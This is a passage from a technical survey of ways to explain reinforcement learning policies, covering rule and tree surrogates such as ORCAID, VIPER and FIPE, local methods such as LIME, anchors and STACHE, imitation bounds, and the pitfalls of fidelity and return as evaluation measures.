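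In an experiment on Pendulum, the researchers replaced ORCAID's linear models with constants. With trees of depth 3, the return fell from 92% to 78%, and the size increased from 59 to 67. Leaving out the merging step hardly changed the return but increased the size to 69.

Learning the rules for MountainCar took about 20 seconds with ORCAID, 40 with Cubist, 10 with RuleFit and 5 with a decision tree. For Half Cheetah, a running robot with 17 features and six motors, it took 30 minutes with ORCAID, 22 minutes with Cubist, 2 minutes with RuleFit and 15 seconds with a decision tree.

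### Using the rules to find mistakes in the policy

Testers often don't know the right output for an input, but they may know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, describes this approach, called metamorphic testing. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents that play Pac-Man or drive on a highway. The method extracts rules from a policy, such as when to go north towards a pellet, and uses the symmetry of the game to produce matching rules for other directions. It then forces the agent to follow a new rule. If the return increases, the agent was making a mistake in the situations the rule covers.

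The ORCAID researchers mirrored a rule by reversing the sign of a feature's weight in the rule's conditions. The agent used the rule's linear model in the mirrored region and the target policy everywhere else. For each surrogate, they tried 25 random choices of rules and features. They ran each for 500 episodes and tested whether its return was significantly higher than the unmodified policy's.

The table shows the results for mirroring one region along one feature. Each cell gives the share of runs in which at least one mirrored rule improved the policy, followed by the largest improvement. The researchers could test Cubist and RuleFit only on tasks with one motor, because the rules these methods produce for different motors don't share regions.

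| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 89%, 5.8% | 100%, 4.9% | – | – |
| Inverted Pendulum | 33%, 15% | 22%, 17% | 33%, 24% | 50%, 13% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 50%, 4.6% | 17%, 2.8% | 83%, 5.0% | 67%, 2.1% |
| Reacher | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Swimmer | 100%, 2.5% | 89%, 2.0% | – | – |
| Hopper | 100%, 5.8% | 100%, 9.1% | – | – |
| Half Cheetah | 100%, 2.9% | 38%, 2.6% | – | – |

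ORCAID's rules found mistakes more often than trees did in four tasks and less often in one. In the two tasks where all four methods were tested, Cubist and RuleFit found mistakes at least as often as ORCAID, although the researchers conclude that ORCAID is more consistent than the other methods. Even a surrogate with only two regions could be useful, since mirroring one of them in Hopper improved the policy in 67% of runs.

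A higher return shows that the policy could do better in the mirrored region, but not that it failed to learn a symmetry. In the cart example, the rule for positions above 0.5 is to apply a force of −1. ORCAID would mirror the condition to "below −0.5" but keep the force of −1, which pushes the cart away from its target. A true mirror image would reverse the force too. The researchers assume that the same linear model works on both sides, but here that would hold only if the model had no constant term.

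The improvement may also be unrelated to mirroring. In Inverted Double Pendulum, the surrogate had a higher return than the target even without mirrored rules, so replacing part of the network with almost any of its linear models might help. Enforcing the original rules in their own regions would be a useful control.

### When a list of rules is too long

Gjærum and colleagues distinguish models that a person can understand as a whole from models whose parts a person can understand separately. They place all their docking trees in the second group, including the one with 100 leaves.

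ORCAID's model for Half Cheetah doesn't clearly belong in either group. Its size of 3,215 is about 2.5% of the roughly 129,000 parameters in the target's network, but nobody could keep that many numbers in mind. Even one decision can involve six conditions with up to 17 weights each, followed by six linear models. With only two regions, the size falls to 101, but the return falls to 18% of the target's. A surrogate short enough to read would therefore leave out most of what makes this policy successful.

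The researchers asked six language models to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. ORCAID averaged 4.5 on Inverted Pendulum, where its rules were shortest, and 2.6 on Hopper and Half Cheetah, where they were longest. Ordinary trees scored slightly higher on those last two tasks. But two of the 15 questions asked directly about the number of regions and parameters, so the ratings partly reflect the size of the explanations. The researchers left a study with people for future work.

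People can misread even a short list. One surrogate for Swimmer, a robot with two joints that pushes itself through a fluid, has only two regions. The researchers interpret one as a recovery stroke, in which both torques are negative, and say the formulas show this. But a straight, motionless swimmer belongs to that region, and the formula for the first joint gives a positive torque of about 0.4.

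## Explaining a single decision

A list of 100 regions doesn't help a passenger who wants to know why the car just braked. Local explanations describe a policy only around one state, so they can stay short even when the policy is complicated. A local linear fit estimates how small changes in each feature affect the action. An anchor is a condition under which the policy very probably makes the same decision. STACHE, a method for policies with discrete states, finds the connected states in which the action stays the same and the smallest changes to the state that alter the action.

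### A linear fit around one state

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to explain single outputs of any classifier. To explain why a policy chose an action in a state s, LIME samples other states z around s and records the policy's output f(z) for each of them, such as the probability of the action. It then looks for the linear model g that minimises

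Σ e^(−D(s, z)²/σ²) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The exponential is the weight of a sample, which falls as the distance D(s, z) grows. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the number of nonzero weights in g. When Tappler and colleagues apply LIME to policies, they treat each action as a class, so every available action gets its own explanation.

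The width matters most near a threshold. The cart controller from the previous section applies a force of −2x between −0.5 and 0.5, and a constant force of 1 or −1 outside that range. The table shows the slope that LIME would find on either side of the threshold at 0.5, assuming many samples spread evenly over a wide range of positions.

| Width σ | Slope at x = 0.4 | Slope at x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
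| 0.1 | −1.84 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | −1.21 | −0.78 |
| 1 | −0.91 | −0.77 |
| 2 | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| Actual slope | −2 | 0 |

With a width of 0.1, the two explanations are nearly correct. With a width of 2, they are almost identical, although the controller reacts strongly to the position at 0.4 and not at all at 0.6. With a width of 0.5, the line fitted around 0.6 gives a force of −0.81 at 0.6 itself, instead of the correct −1.

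*s-LIME* (2022) cites work that found LIME to be less stable at smaller widths, meaning that two runs on the same input are more likely to give different explanations. If the samples come from a wide area, a small width leaves only a few of them close enough to s to influence the fit.

### How accurate linear fits are

LIME's default width is ¾√n for n features, or 2.1 for the eight features of LunarLander, measured in standard deviations if the features are standardised. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue that a neighbourhood this wide isn't truly local. They explained three kinds of classifier on five datasets and measured the root-mean-square difference between the explanation's probabilities and the classifier's.

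They compared LIME with two alternatives. LEMON also fits a linear model, but draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood instead of sampling widely and reweighting. Their own method, HF-LIME, samples in the same way and fits a piecewise linear model. These are the errors for a neural network trained on wine data with 13 features:

| Width σ | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
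| 1 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |

Across all the experiments, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement therefore came from better samples, and the rest from using a nonlinear surrogate. On breast cancer data, LIME's error at the default width reached 0.985 for the neural network, which is worse than always guessing a probability of 0.5, because the error of that guess can't exceed 0.5.

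In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested LIME on trained agents rather than classifiers. In one test, they set the features LIME ranked most important to zero and measured how often the agent still chose the same action. They then did the same with the features ranked least important. If the ranking is good, the agent rarely chooses the same action in the first case and usually does in the second.

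| Task | Most important features hidden | Least important features hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball game (520 features) | 0.215 | 0.779 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.323 | 0.472 |
| Cart Pole | 0.613 | 0.564 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.559 | 0.511 |

In Cart Pole and Flappy Bird, hiding the supposedly unimportant features changed the agent's action more often than hiding the important ones. The tasks are suitable for the test, since a method that computes Shapley values for a tree-based surrogate scored 0.134 and 0.960 in Cart Pole.

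LIME did much better when Xiong and colleagues added a little random noise to features instead of setting them to zero. In Cart Pole, noise on the top-ranked features changed the network's output about twice as much as noise on the lowest-ranked ones. In Lunar Lander and the basketball game, LIME had the best scores of all seven methods. The two results are compatible because a local slope measures the effect of a small change, whereas setting a feature to zero may be a large change, or almost none if the feature was already close to zero.

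LIME's explanations were also the least stable of the seven in the basketball game and Flappy Bird. Each explanation took about 10 seconds in the basketball game, too slow to explain decisions as they happen, but less than 0.15 seconds in Lunar Lander.

### Conditions under which the decision recurs

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that is true of the input to be explained and nearly always leads to the same decision. Two probabilities describe it, both computed over random variations z of the input:

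- The precision is the probability that z leads to the same decision, given that z satisfies the rule.
- The coverage is the probability that z satisfies the rule.

A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. The anchor with the highest coverage is the best explanation because it applies most widely. Suppose we want to explain the cart's full push to the left at 0.6, and the variations are spread evenly from −2 to 2.

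| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| position above 0.3 | 88.2% | 42.5% |
| position above 0.45 | 96.8% | 38.8% |
| position above 0.5 | 100% | 37.5% |
| position above 1 | 100% | 25% |

The last rule isn't true of a cart at 0.6, so it could only explain a push made when the cart is further to the right. With a precision threshold of 95%, "above 0.45" beats the exact rule, "above 0.5", because its coverage is higher. The choice also depends on the range of the variations. If they ranged only from −1 to 1, "above 0.45" would have a precision of 90.9% and would no longer be an anchor.

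A controller's decision often depends on the last few seconds as well as the present. In *Temporal Logic Explanations for Dynamic Decision Systems*, Chiu, Le Ny and David (2024) therefore write anchors in signal temporal logic. Chiu's master's thesis, *Explainability and reliability for automated dynamic decision systems* (2022), includes the version of the article that the group submitted to *Artificial Intelligence*.

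The building blocks are conditions such as "the speed was above 45 at every step from four to two seconds ago" (G) or "at some step" in that interval (F). The algorithm joins several of them with "and". With 450 building blocks, there are about 1.7 billion ways to choose four, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo. The search starts from a formula that is always true and repeats four steps:

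1. **Selection.** It moves from the current formula to longer ones, at each step choosing the formula with the highest estimated precision plus a margin for uncertainty. In the basic version the margin is √(2 ln N / n), where n is the number of samples that satisfy the formula and N is the number for the shorter formula it extends. Formulas with few samples thus get a chance too.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a formula that it hasn't tested, it adds all the formulas that extend this one by one condition.
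3. **Simulation.** It generates a batch of random inputs, typically 256, and runs the system on each. If none satisfies the formula, it discards the formula.
4. **Back-propagation.** It updates the precision estimates of the formula and of all the shorter ones on the path.

Once the estimates are accurate enough, the algorithm picks the extension with the highest estimated precision minus the margin, and keeps extending it until it finds an anchor or reaches a maximum length. Finally, it loosens the conditions to raise the coverage while the precision stays above the threshold.

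In Chiu's illustration, a thermostat switches off if the temperature was above 20 °C at least once in the last two readings. The readings were 19 °C and 21 °C. "The second reading was above 20" and "at least one reading was above 20" both have a precision of 100%, but the algorithm returns the second formula, which matches the thermostat's actual rule, because it covers more cases.

### A gearbox and a collision-avoidance system

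Chiu first tested the algorithm on five alarms with known rules that monitored a simulated car. The algorithm had to explain why each alarm went off. It recovered four of the rules exactly and found a nearly equivalent formula for the fifth, taking between 22 minutes and seven hours. However, the algorithm can only choose thresholds from a list of candidates, and the list included the correct ones, such as 4,750 revolutions per minute.

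In a harder case, the driver of the simulated car presses the throttle to the floor to pass another vehicle, and the automatic gearbox shifts from fourth gear to third. The algorithm explained this with three conditions:

- the throttle was more than 90% open one second earlier;
- the speed was above 45 mph from four to two seconds earlier;
- the speed was below 70 mph at some point from four seconds to one second earlier.

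The first condition alone had a precision of 91.2%, adding the second raised it to 95.6%, and the complete formula reached 99.4%. The formula fits the gearbox's shift schedule, which the algorithm didn't have access to. Above 70 mph the car would have stayed in fourth gear, and below 45 mph it would have shifted down to second. The search took about an hour.

The other system was ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to avoid collisions. In the simulation it recommended a strong right turn for ten seconds, then a weak one. The explanation for the change was that at some point in the previous four seconds the other aircraft had been behind the drone on its left and had been more than 3,500 metres away. This explanation had a precision of 100% and took four hours to find.

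This result is a little puzzling because the formula sets no upper limit on the distance, so it seems to fit the later moments, when the system advised no turn, just as well. It explains why the danger had decreased, but not why the system advised a weak turn instead of none. The precision would make more sense if the other random encounters rarely reached that later stage by the time of the decision, or if the test counted any end to the strong turn as the same decision.

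The gearbox follows fixed rules, and the ACAS Xu networks learned by supervised training to reproduce a table of scores, so neither system learned by reinforcement. The algorithm would also work for a reinforcement learning policy because it needs only inputs and decisions. However, these experiments don't show how long it would take with dozens of features.

The precision also depends on how the random inputs are generated. In the gearbox simulation, the throttle jumps to a new random value every second, which few drivers would do, so 99.4% isn't the probability that the gearbox shifts to third on a real road. Chiu warns that almost every rule looks precise if the samples are too close to the original input, and that the decision rarely recurs if they are too far away. Chiu leaves the effect of this choice on the explanations for future work.

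### The region where the action stays the same

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does not use sampling. Its method applies to deterministic policies whose states consist of discrete variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus 1 for each categorical variable that differs. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1.

The robustness region of a state s contains every state reachable from s by moving from neighbour to neighbour without the policy's action changing. The minimal counterfactuals are the states closest to s in which the policy takes a different action. Saulières describes a wider group of methods that use such nearby states to explain why a policy takes one action rather than another.

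STACHE finds both with a breadth-first search, which visits nearer states before more distant ones:

1. Put s in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and ask the policy for its action.
3. If the action is the same as in s, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't search beyond it.
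5. When the queue is empty, keep the counterfactuals with the smallest distance from s.

Elashkin and Grumberg prove that every state in the result belongs to the region, and that a shorter version of the search, which stops at the distance of the nearest counterfactual, finds exactly the minimal counterfactuals. The second proof requires every combination of values to count as a state. If some are excluded, the search may have to go around them and take more steps to reach a state than that state's distance.

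STACHE was tested on the Taxi environment, which has 500 states. Each state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. The table shows two states and a deep Q-network at different stages of training.

| Situation | Training | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| taxi is at the waiting passenger | none | north, into a wall | 9 |
| taxi is at the waiting passenger | half | pick up | 3 |
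| taxi is at the waiting passenger | full | pick up | 3 |
| taxi must drive to the passenger | half | north, the wrong way | 1 |
| taxi must drive to the passenger | full | south | 125 |

The small region for "pick up" is what a good policy should have, because picking up is right only when the taxi and passenger are in the same place. Moving either one changes the action, so only the destination can vary. The large region for "south" also makes sense, because that direction is right for many combinations of passenger and destination. A region's size therefore indicates quality only if the reader knows how specific the right action is. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that regions shrink during training for precise actions and grow for navigation, but they report these sizes for only two states.

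The same ambiguity affects their other experiment, in which a PPO agent crosses an empty 6 × 6 grid. The region for "move forward" has 16 states in one case and only two in another. Elashkin and Grumberg call the second decision brittle because slight noise would make the agent turn. But an agent on a grid has to turn somewhere, and the cell next to the turning point will always have a nearby counterfactual. To show a flaw, they would need to check whether the actions in nearby states are wrong or merely different.

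### The cost of an exact answer

STACHE needs one query to the policy for every state in the region and on its boundary. This is trivial for 125 states, but a region can contain a large share of all the states. The shorter search covers only the states up to the nearest counterfactual, so it needs few queries if that is one step away. The most stable decisions therefore need the most queries to explain. With ten numerical variables, there are 1,561 states within a distance of 3, about 36,000 within 5 and about 8 million within 10.

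Continuous features require a grid, and the result is exact only at the grid points. The table compares the three explanations for the cart at position 0.6, assuming that STACHE uses positions in steps of 0.1.

| Method | Explanation | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, width 0.5 | The force changes by −0.78 per unit of position. | an approximation, with an error that the samples can estimate |
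| Anchor, 95% threshold | The cart pushes left with full force if the position is above 0.45. | a probability, for the chosen distribution of inputs |
| STACHE | The force is −1 at every grid point from 0.5 upwards, and changes at 0.4. | an exact region, for the chosen grid |

STACHE's answer is the most reliable, but it gives no reason to choose one state in the region over another as a summary. A region with thousands of states needs a further description, such as a rule or a plot, which can itself be inaccurate.

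### States that never occur

LIME and STACHE both run the policy on synthetic states. Varying the features independently can produce combinations that never occur, as with some Shapley values, so LIME's weights may partly reflect meaningless outputs. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) addresses this by recording the states that a trained radar agent experiences and using each feature's mean and variance to guide the sampling. This keeps each feature in a realistic range but ignores correlations between features, so the combinations can still be impossible.

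STACHE deliberately includes states that the agent may never reach, to explore how the policy would respond. In Taxi, 96 of the 500 states are unreachable, almost all because the passenger would be waiting at the destination. This probably affects the "pick up" example, where the region has only three states although there are four possible destinations. The missing destination is presumably the passenger's own location. The explanation would then include a change of action in a situation the taxi never faces.

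An engineer who worries about a faulty sensor needs to know what the policy does with impossible inputs, but a passenger asking about an ordinary trip doesn't. STACHE could serve both by marking which states in the region the agent has visited. Chiu's simulations avoid impossible inputs by randomising the throttle or the starting positions and letting the simulator compute everything else, so the inputs are physically possible, even if unlikely.

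### From single decisions to the whole policy

A set of correct local explanations can still fail to describe the policy as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing people a small, varied selection of them to convey overall behaviour, but they also warn that a feature can be important around one input and unimportant overall, or the reverse. For the cart, a narrow fit at 0.2 gives a slope of −2 and one at 0.8 gives a slope of 0. Both are right, but they don't show where between 0.2 and 0.8 the behaviour changes, or whether it changes more than once.

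Anchors can contradict each other. "Above 0.45, the cart pushes with full force" has a precision of 96.8%, and "between −0.5 and 0.5, it pushes with less than full force" is almost always true. At 0.47, both rules apply. Each rule is a good explanation of the decision the algorithm found it for, but a list of such rules needs a way to settle conflicts.

STACHE's regions never conflict, because every state belongs to exactly one of them. In a small environment, the regions could cover all the states, but the result would only be a table of the policy's actions. In Taxi, querying the policy 500 times would produce that table directly. If many regions are as small as those for "pick up", grouping the states hardly shortens the table.

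In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical definition of an informative explanation: it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the output. Neither the slope at a single point nor a single counterfactual is informative if the function can be any differentiable function, because such a function can do almost anything a short distance away. Anchors aren't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

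Local explanations become informative if something limits how quickly the function can change, such as a bound on its slope and curvature or on the depth of the tree. They are also informative if they are guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. STACHE's region provides such a guarantee, because the policy takes the same action in every state it contains. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a function with useful local explanations at every point must already be simple. A short global surrogate could describe such a policy, so it would hardly need local explanations.

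## How the explanations are tested against the real policy

The seven cases test their explanations in different ways, and a good result on one test doesn't imply a good result on another.

| Method | What the test compares | States or runs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search with retraining | action probabilities | 5,000 random states | a known correct formula and a random search |
| TLNet | labels of whole runs | held-out runs of the target policy and a random walk | three other formula learners |
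| PriTL | probability of satisfying a formula | all runs that the Markov chain allows | other trained policies |
| SILVER | return | 10 episodes played by the surrogate | the target policy |
| Atari surrogates | actions and return | recorded episodes, and episodes played by the surrogate | the target policy and other surrogates |
| ORCAID | squared error and return | test states, and 1,000 episodes played by the surrogate | three other rule and tree learners |
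| LIME, anchors and STACHE | the action or its probability | artificial states around one state | other local methods, or none |

Only the formula search and PriTL compare the target with other trained policies. SILVER's test doesn't compare actions at all.

### Four measures and how they mislead

For a target policy π and a surrogate π̂, the main measures are:

- The share of equal actions, the usual meaning of fidelity, is the fraction of test states in which π̂(s) = π(s).
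- The squared error is the average of (π̂(s) − π(s))², for actions that are real quantities.
- The divergence compares action probabilities, as in the weighted score of the formula search.
- The return ratio is the surrogate's average return divided by the target's.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a task in which, of two surrogates, the one with higher fidelity earns the lower return. In an adapted version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The target policy moves right 19 times and then climbs down a hatch to a prize worth 100. Trying to climb down anywhere else ends the run with nothing. Beyond the hatch is a dead end, and at the far left of the corridor is a prize worth 99.

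| Policy | Same action as the target, on the target's route | Return | "Eventually reaches a prize" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100% | 100 | true |
| Always right | 95% | 0 | false |
| Always left | 0% | 99 | true |

The rule "always right" matches 19 of the target's 20 actions but gets no return, while "always left" matches none of them and gets 99% of the return. Neither rule describes an agent heading for a hatch.

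If a policy moves right in 95% of states, a rule that always predicts "move right" has a fidelity of 95%, so a surrogate's fidelity means little without this baseline. A surrogate with 96% fidelity would make only a fifth fewer errors than the constant rule. Reporting agreement separately for each action also helps. In the corridor, the constant rule scores 100% for moving right and 0% for climbing down.

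Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, also report a looser measure of fidelity. Their decision tree agrees with a PPO policy's first choice in 78.3% of test states, but its top-three agreement is 99.9%. The higher figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tree mostly picks one of two switching actions. If the policy nearly always ranks both in its top three, a rule that always picked one of them would score almost as well.

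A high return also doesn't show that a tree copies its target well. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree earned 233 in LunarLander and its target only 149, so the tree must often have acted differently. The ratio of the tree's return to the target's is also misleading when both are negative. In another task in the same paper, the tree earned −86 and the target −84, which gives a ratio of 102% even though the tree did slightly worse.

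It is easy to check whether a temporal formula is true of the target policy. If it holds in all of 500 independent runs, one can be 95% confident that the target violates it in fewer than 0.6% of runs. But "eventually reaches a prize" is also true of the policy "always left" and of every other policy that finds either prize, and comparing the target with random-walk negatives wouldn't reveal this.

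Squared error can favour a surrogate that averages two good actions into a bad one. For example, a target that flies a drone around trees might steer 1 (hard right) when a tree is slightly to the left and −1 (hard left) when it is slightly to the right. If both cases are equally common, a surrogate that always steers 0 (straight ahead) has a mean squared error of 1 and hits every tree, while one that always steers 1 has a mean squared error of 2 but may well miss them all.

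Divergence and fidelity can also rank surrogates in opposite orders. Suppose the target chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. One surrogate has probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another has 0.99 and 0.01. The first has a divergence of 0.0008, but its most likely action is wrong. The second has the right most likely action and a divergence of 0.62. The first is the better copy if the agent draws its actions at random, but not if it always takes the most likely action. A test therefore has to run the policy the way its users do.

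Each measure misses something, so it makes sense to report several. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for a tree that imitates a balancing controller. It reports the share of episodes in which the tree maintains balance for 1,000 steps, the average return over 50 episodes, and the squared error and correlation of the torques.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

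A surrogate can match the target policy on the states the target visits and still fail when it controls the agent. Its first mistake may lead to a state that was not in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound for plain imitation. Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the surrogate picks a wrong action with probability ε in the target's visited states. Then

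cost of the surrogate ≤ cost of the target + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. No better bound is possible in general, because in some tasks the extra cost does grow with T².

In a 500-step run, 99% fidelity gives a bound of 500² · 0.01 = 2,500 on the extra cost. The cost can't exceed 500 anyway, so this bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing an extra cost of at most 5 would take 99.998% fidelity.

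How much an error matters in practice depends on whether the agent can recover from it. Suppose a robot follows a narrow path for 500 steps, with a 1% chance of leaving it at each step. On average, it spends about 400 steps off the path if it never finds its way back, but about 15 if it always returns within three steps.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to train the surrogate on the states that it reaches itself:

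1. Run the target policy, record its states and actions, and fit a surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the target policy what it would do in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the data and fit the surrogate again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the surrogate that does best on validation runs.

This works particularly well for explaining policies, because a neural network can label thousands of odd situations with very little computation, whereas a human driver would soon tire of the task.

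After enough rounds, one of the surrogates satisfies

cost of the surrogate ≤ cost of the target + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the error of the best single surrogate on the states collected over all N rounds. The number u is the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the target takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3 and ε_N is 0.01, the middle term is 15 for a run of 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for plain imitation.

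The bound is linear in T only if u stays small. If a single wrong push makes the pole fall, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss. Bastani and colleagues point out that the loss for decision trees isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

DAgger also can't make a simple surrogate more flexible. If no linear rule fits the target on the collected states, ε_N stays large however many rounds follow. The target may never visit some of those states, and a small surrogate that fits them better may fit the target's usual states worse. This tradeoff is reasonable for a replacement controller but more doubtful for an explanation, so an evaluation should report fidelity on the target's states and on the surrogate's states separately.

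### Why the simplicity of the surrogate matters

Later theory suggests that the quadratic bound is too high when the surrogate is flexible enough. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a surrogate for giving the observed action a low probability. For a deterministic target that uses the same rule at every step, they prove that the surrogate's shortfall in performance grows only linearly with run length. Without further assumptions, no method that queries the target during training, such as DAgger, can do better.

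However, their proof assumes that the target belongs to the surrogate's policy class, which is normally false when a linear surrogate imitates a neural network. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It compares the imitator's error with that of the best model in its class, and shows that the ratio between the two grows with the length of the run when the imitator is trained with the logarithmic loss. A more robust version of the loss limits the growth to roughly linear, and no loss of this type can do better.

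In experiments on partially observable tasks, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the losses of plain imitation depended strongly on the length of the run, while DAgger's depended on it less. Foster and colleagues had found little such dependence in similar tasks when the imitator was flexible enough. The 2025 paper therefore concludes that the main cause may be the imitator's inability to represent the expert, not a shortage of data. If so, recording more runs would do little to improve a linear surrogate that plays badly.

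*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when both the expert and the imitator are simple. It also proves that plain imitation avoids this problem if the expert's data are spread out enough. This supports *ORCAID*'s practice of adding noise to the states and querying the target for its action in the noisy states, although the theorem may not cover that procedure.

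### Weighting the costly mistakes

VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, adds a second idea to DAgger. When it fits a decision tree, it samples each state s in proportion to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the target's expected return from s and Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a. The weight is therefore the loss from the worst possible action in s. Suppose a policy pushes right in 95 of 100 states, where a mistake costs 1, and left in the other five, where a mistake costs 50. The rule "always right" has a fidelity of 95%, but on the weighted sample it agrees with the target only 28% of the time.

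The weighting made the trees much smaller. In a version of Pong with seven named features, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Some tasks still needed large trees. For the running robot Half Cheetah, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 96% of the target's return.

The corridor shows a limitation of the weights, which depend on the worst action available rather than the action the surrogate takes. Climbing down in the wrong place forfeits the prize, so every state on the target's route has the same weight, 100. The weighted loss is therefore still lower for "always right", which earns nothing, than for "always left". The proof that the better policy is chosen applies to a loss based on exactly how much reward the surrogate's own actions lose. That loss is harder to optimise, so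 VIPER trains on the simpler weights.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) pointed out that if a tree can't approximate the target well, the extracted tree performs poorly.

### Rewarding fidelity directly

VIPER's weights serve the return. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that an explanation should agree with the target whether or not agreement pays. Their method, FIPE, scores a surrogate by its return minus a penalty:

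η · (π(a | s) − π̂(a | s))²

The penalty grows with the difference between the two policies' probabilities for an action, and η sets its weight. In each round, FIPE fits a new surrogate, tests it on a few runs, and keeps it if it scores better than the previous one. It also ranks up to ten surrogates from different rounds and drops the worst.

The table shows results from two StarCraft II battles, one with three marines on each side and one with eight.

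| Surrogate | Fidelity, 3 marines | Win rate, 3 marines | Fidelity, 8 marines | Win rate, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battle, FIPE clearly improved the tree's fidelity, and the tree's win rate also rose. In the larger battle, all five surrogates had nearly the same fidelity, but their win rates ranged from 0.7% to 78.8%, and the one with the highest fidelity won only 24% of its games. The surrogates must therefore make their imitation errors in very different states, which fidelity doesn't show because it is averaged over states. Fidelity and return were similarly mismatched in the Atari games.

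Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't reduce the return, because with unlimited data the surrogate converges to the target and the penalty vanishes. This holds only if the surrogate is flexible enough to match the target. A tree small enough to read usually isn't, so its designer has to choose between return and fidelity.

Newer methods combine these ideas. For example, the linear surrogates of Dispoto and colleagues use an advantage term similar in purpose to VIPER's weights and a penalty similar to FIPE's. ORCAID keeps the DAgger loop but leaves out VIPER's weights, so it also works for policies without action values.

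### The linearity score

A linear surrogate raises the additional question of how much of the network is linear at all. For networks that predict a number, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, answers it with the linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here f is the network and g is the linear function that best fits its outputs. A score of 1 means the network is exactly linear on the data, and 0 means g does no better than a constant.

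For each dataset, Eshbaugh compared the network, a linear surrogate of the network, and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. The last three columns show each model's R², the share of the variance in the true values that it explains.

| Dataset | λ | Linear model | Network | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, y = x · sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
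| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The test on synthetic data checks that the score detects a nonlinear function. The more important result comes from the insurance data, where the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but predicts the actual costs worse than a linear model fitted without the network. The network's advantage over a linear model lies in the 8% that the surrogate doesn't reproduce.

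The gap between the two linear models is oddly large, though. If both were least-squares fits to the same data, they could differ only by the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. A gap of 0.11 would make this part about 85% of the network's error, and a linear correction would then raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98. A difference between training and test data may explain some of the gap.

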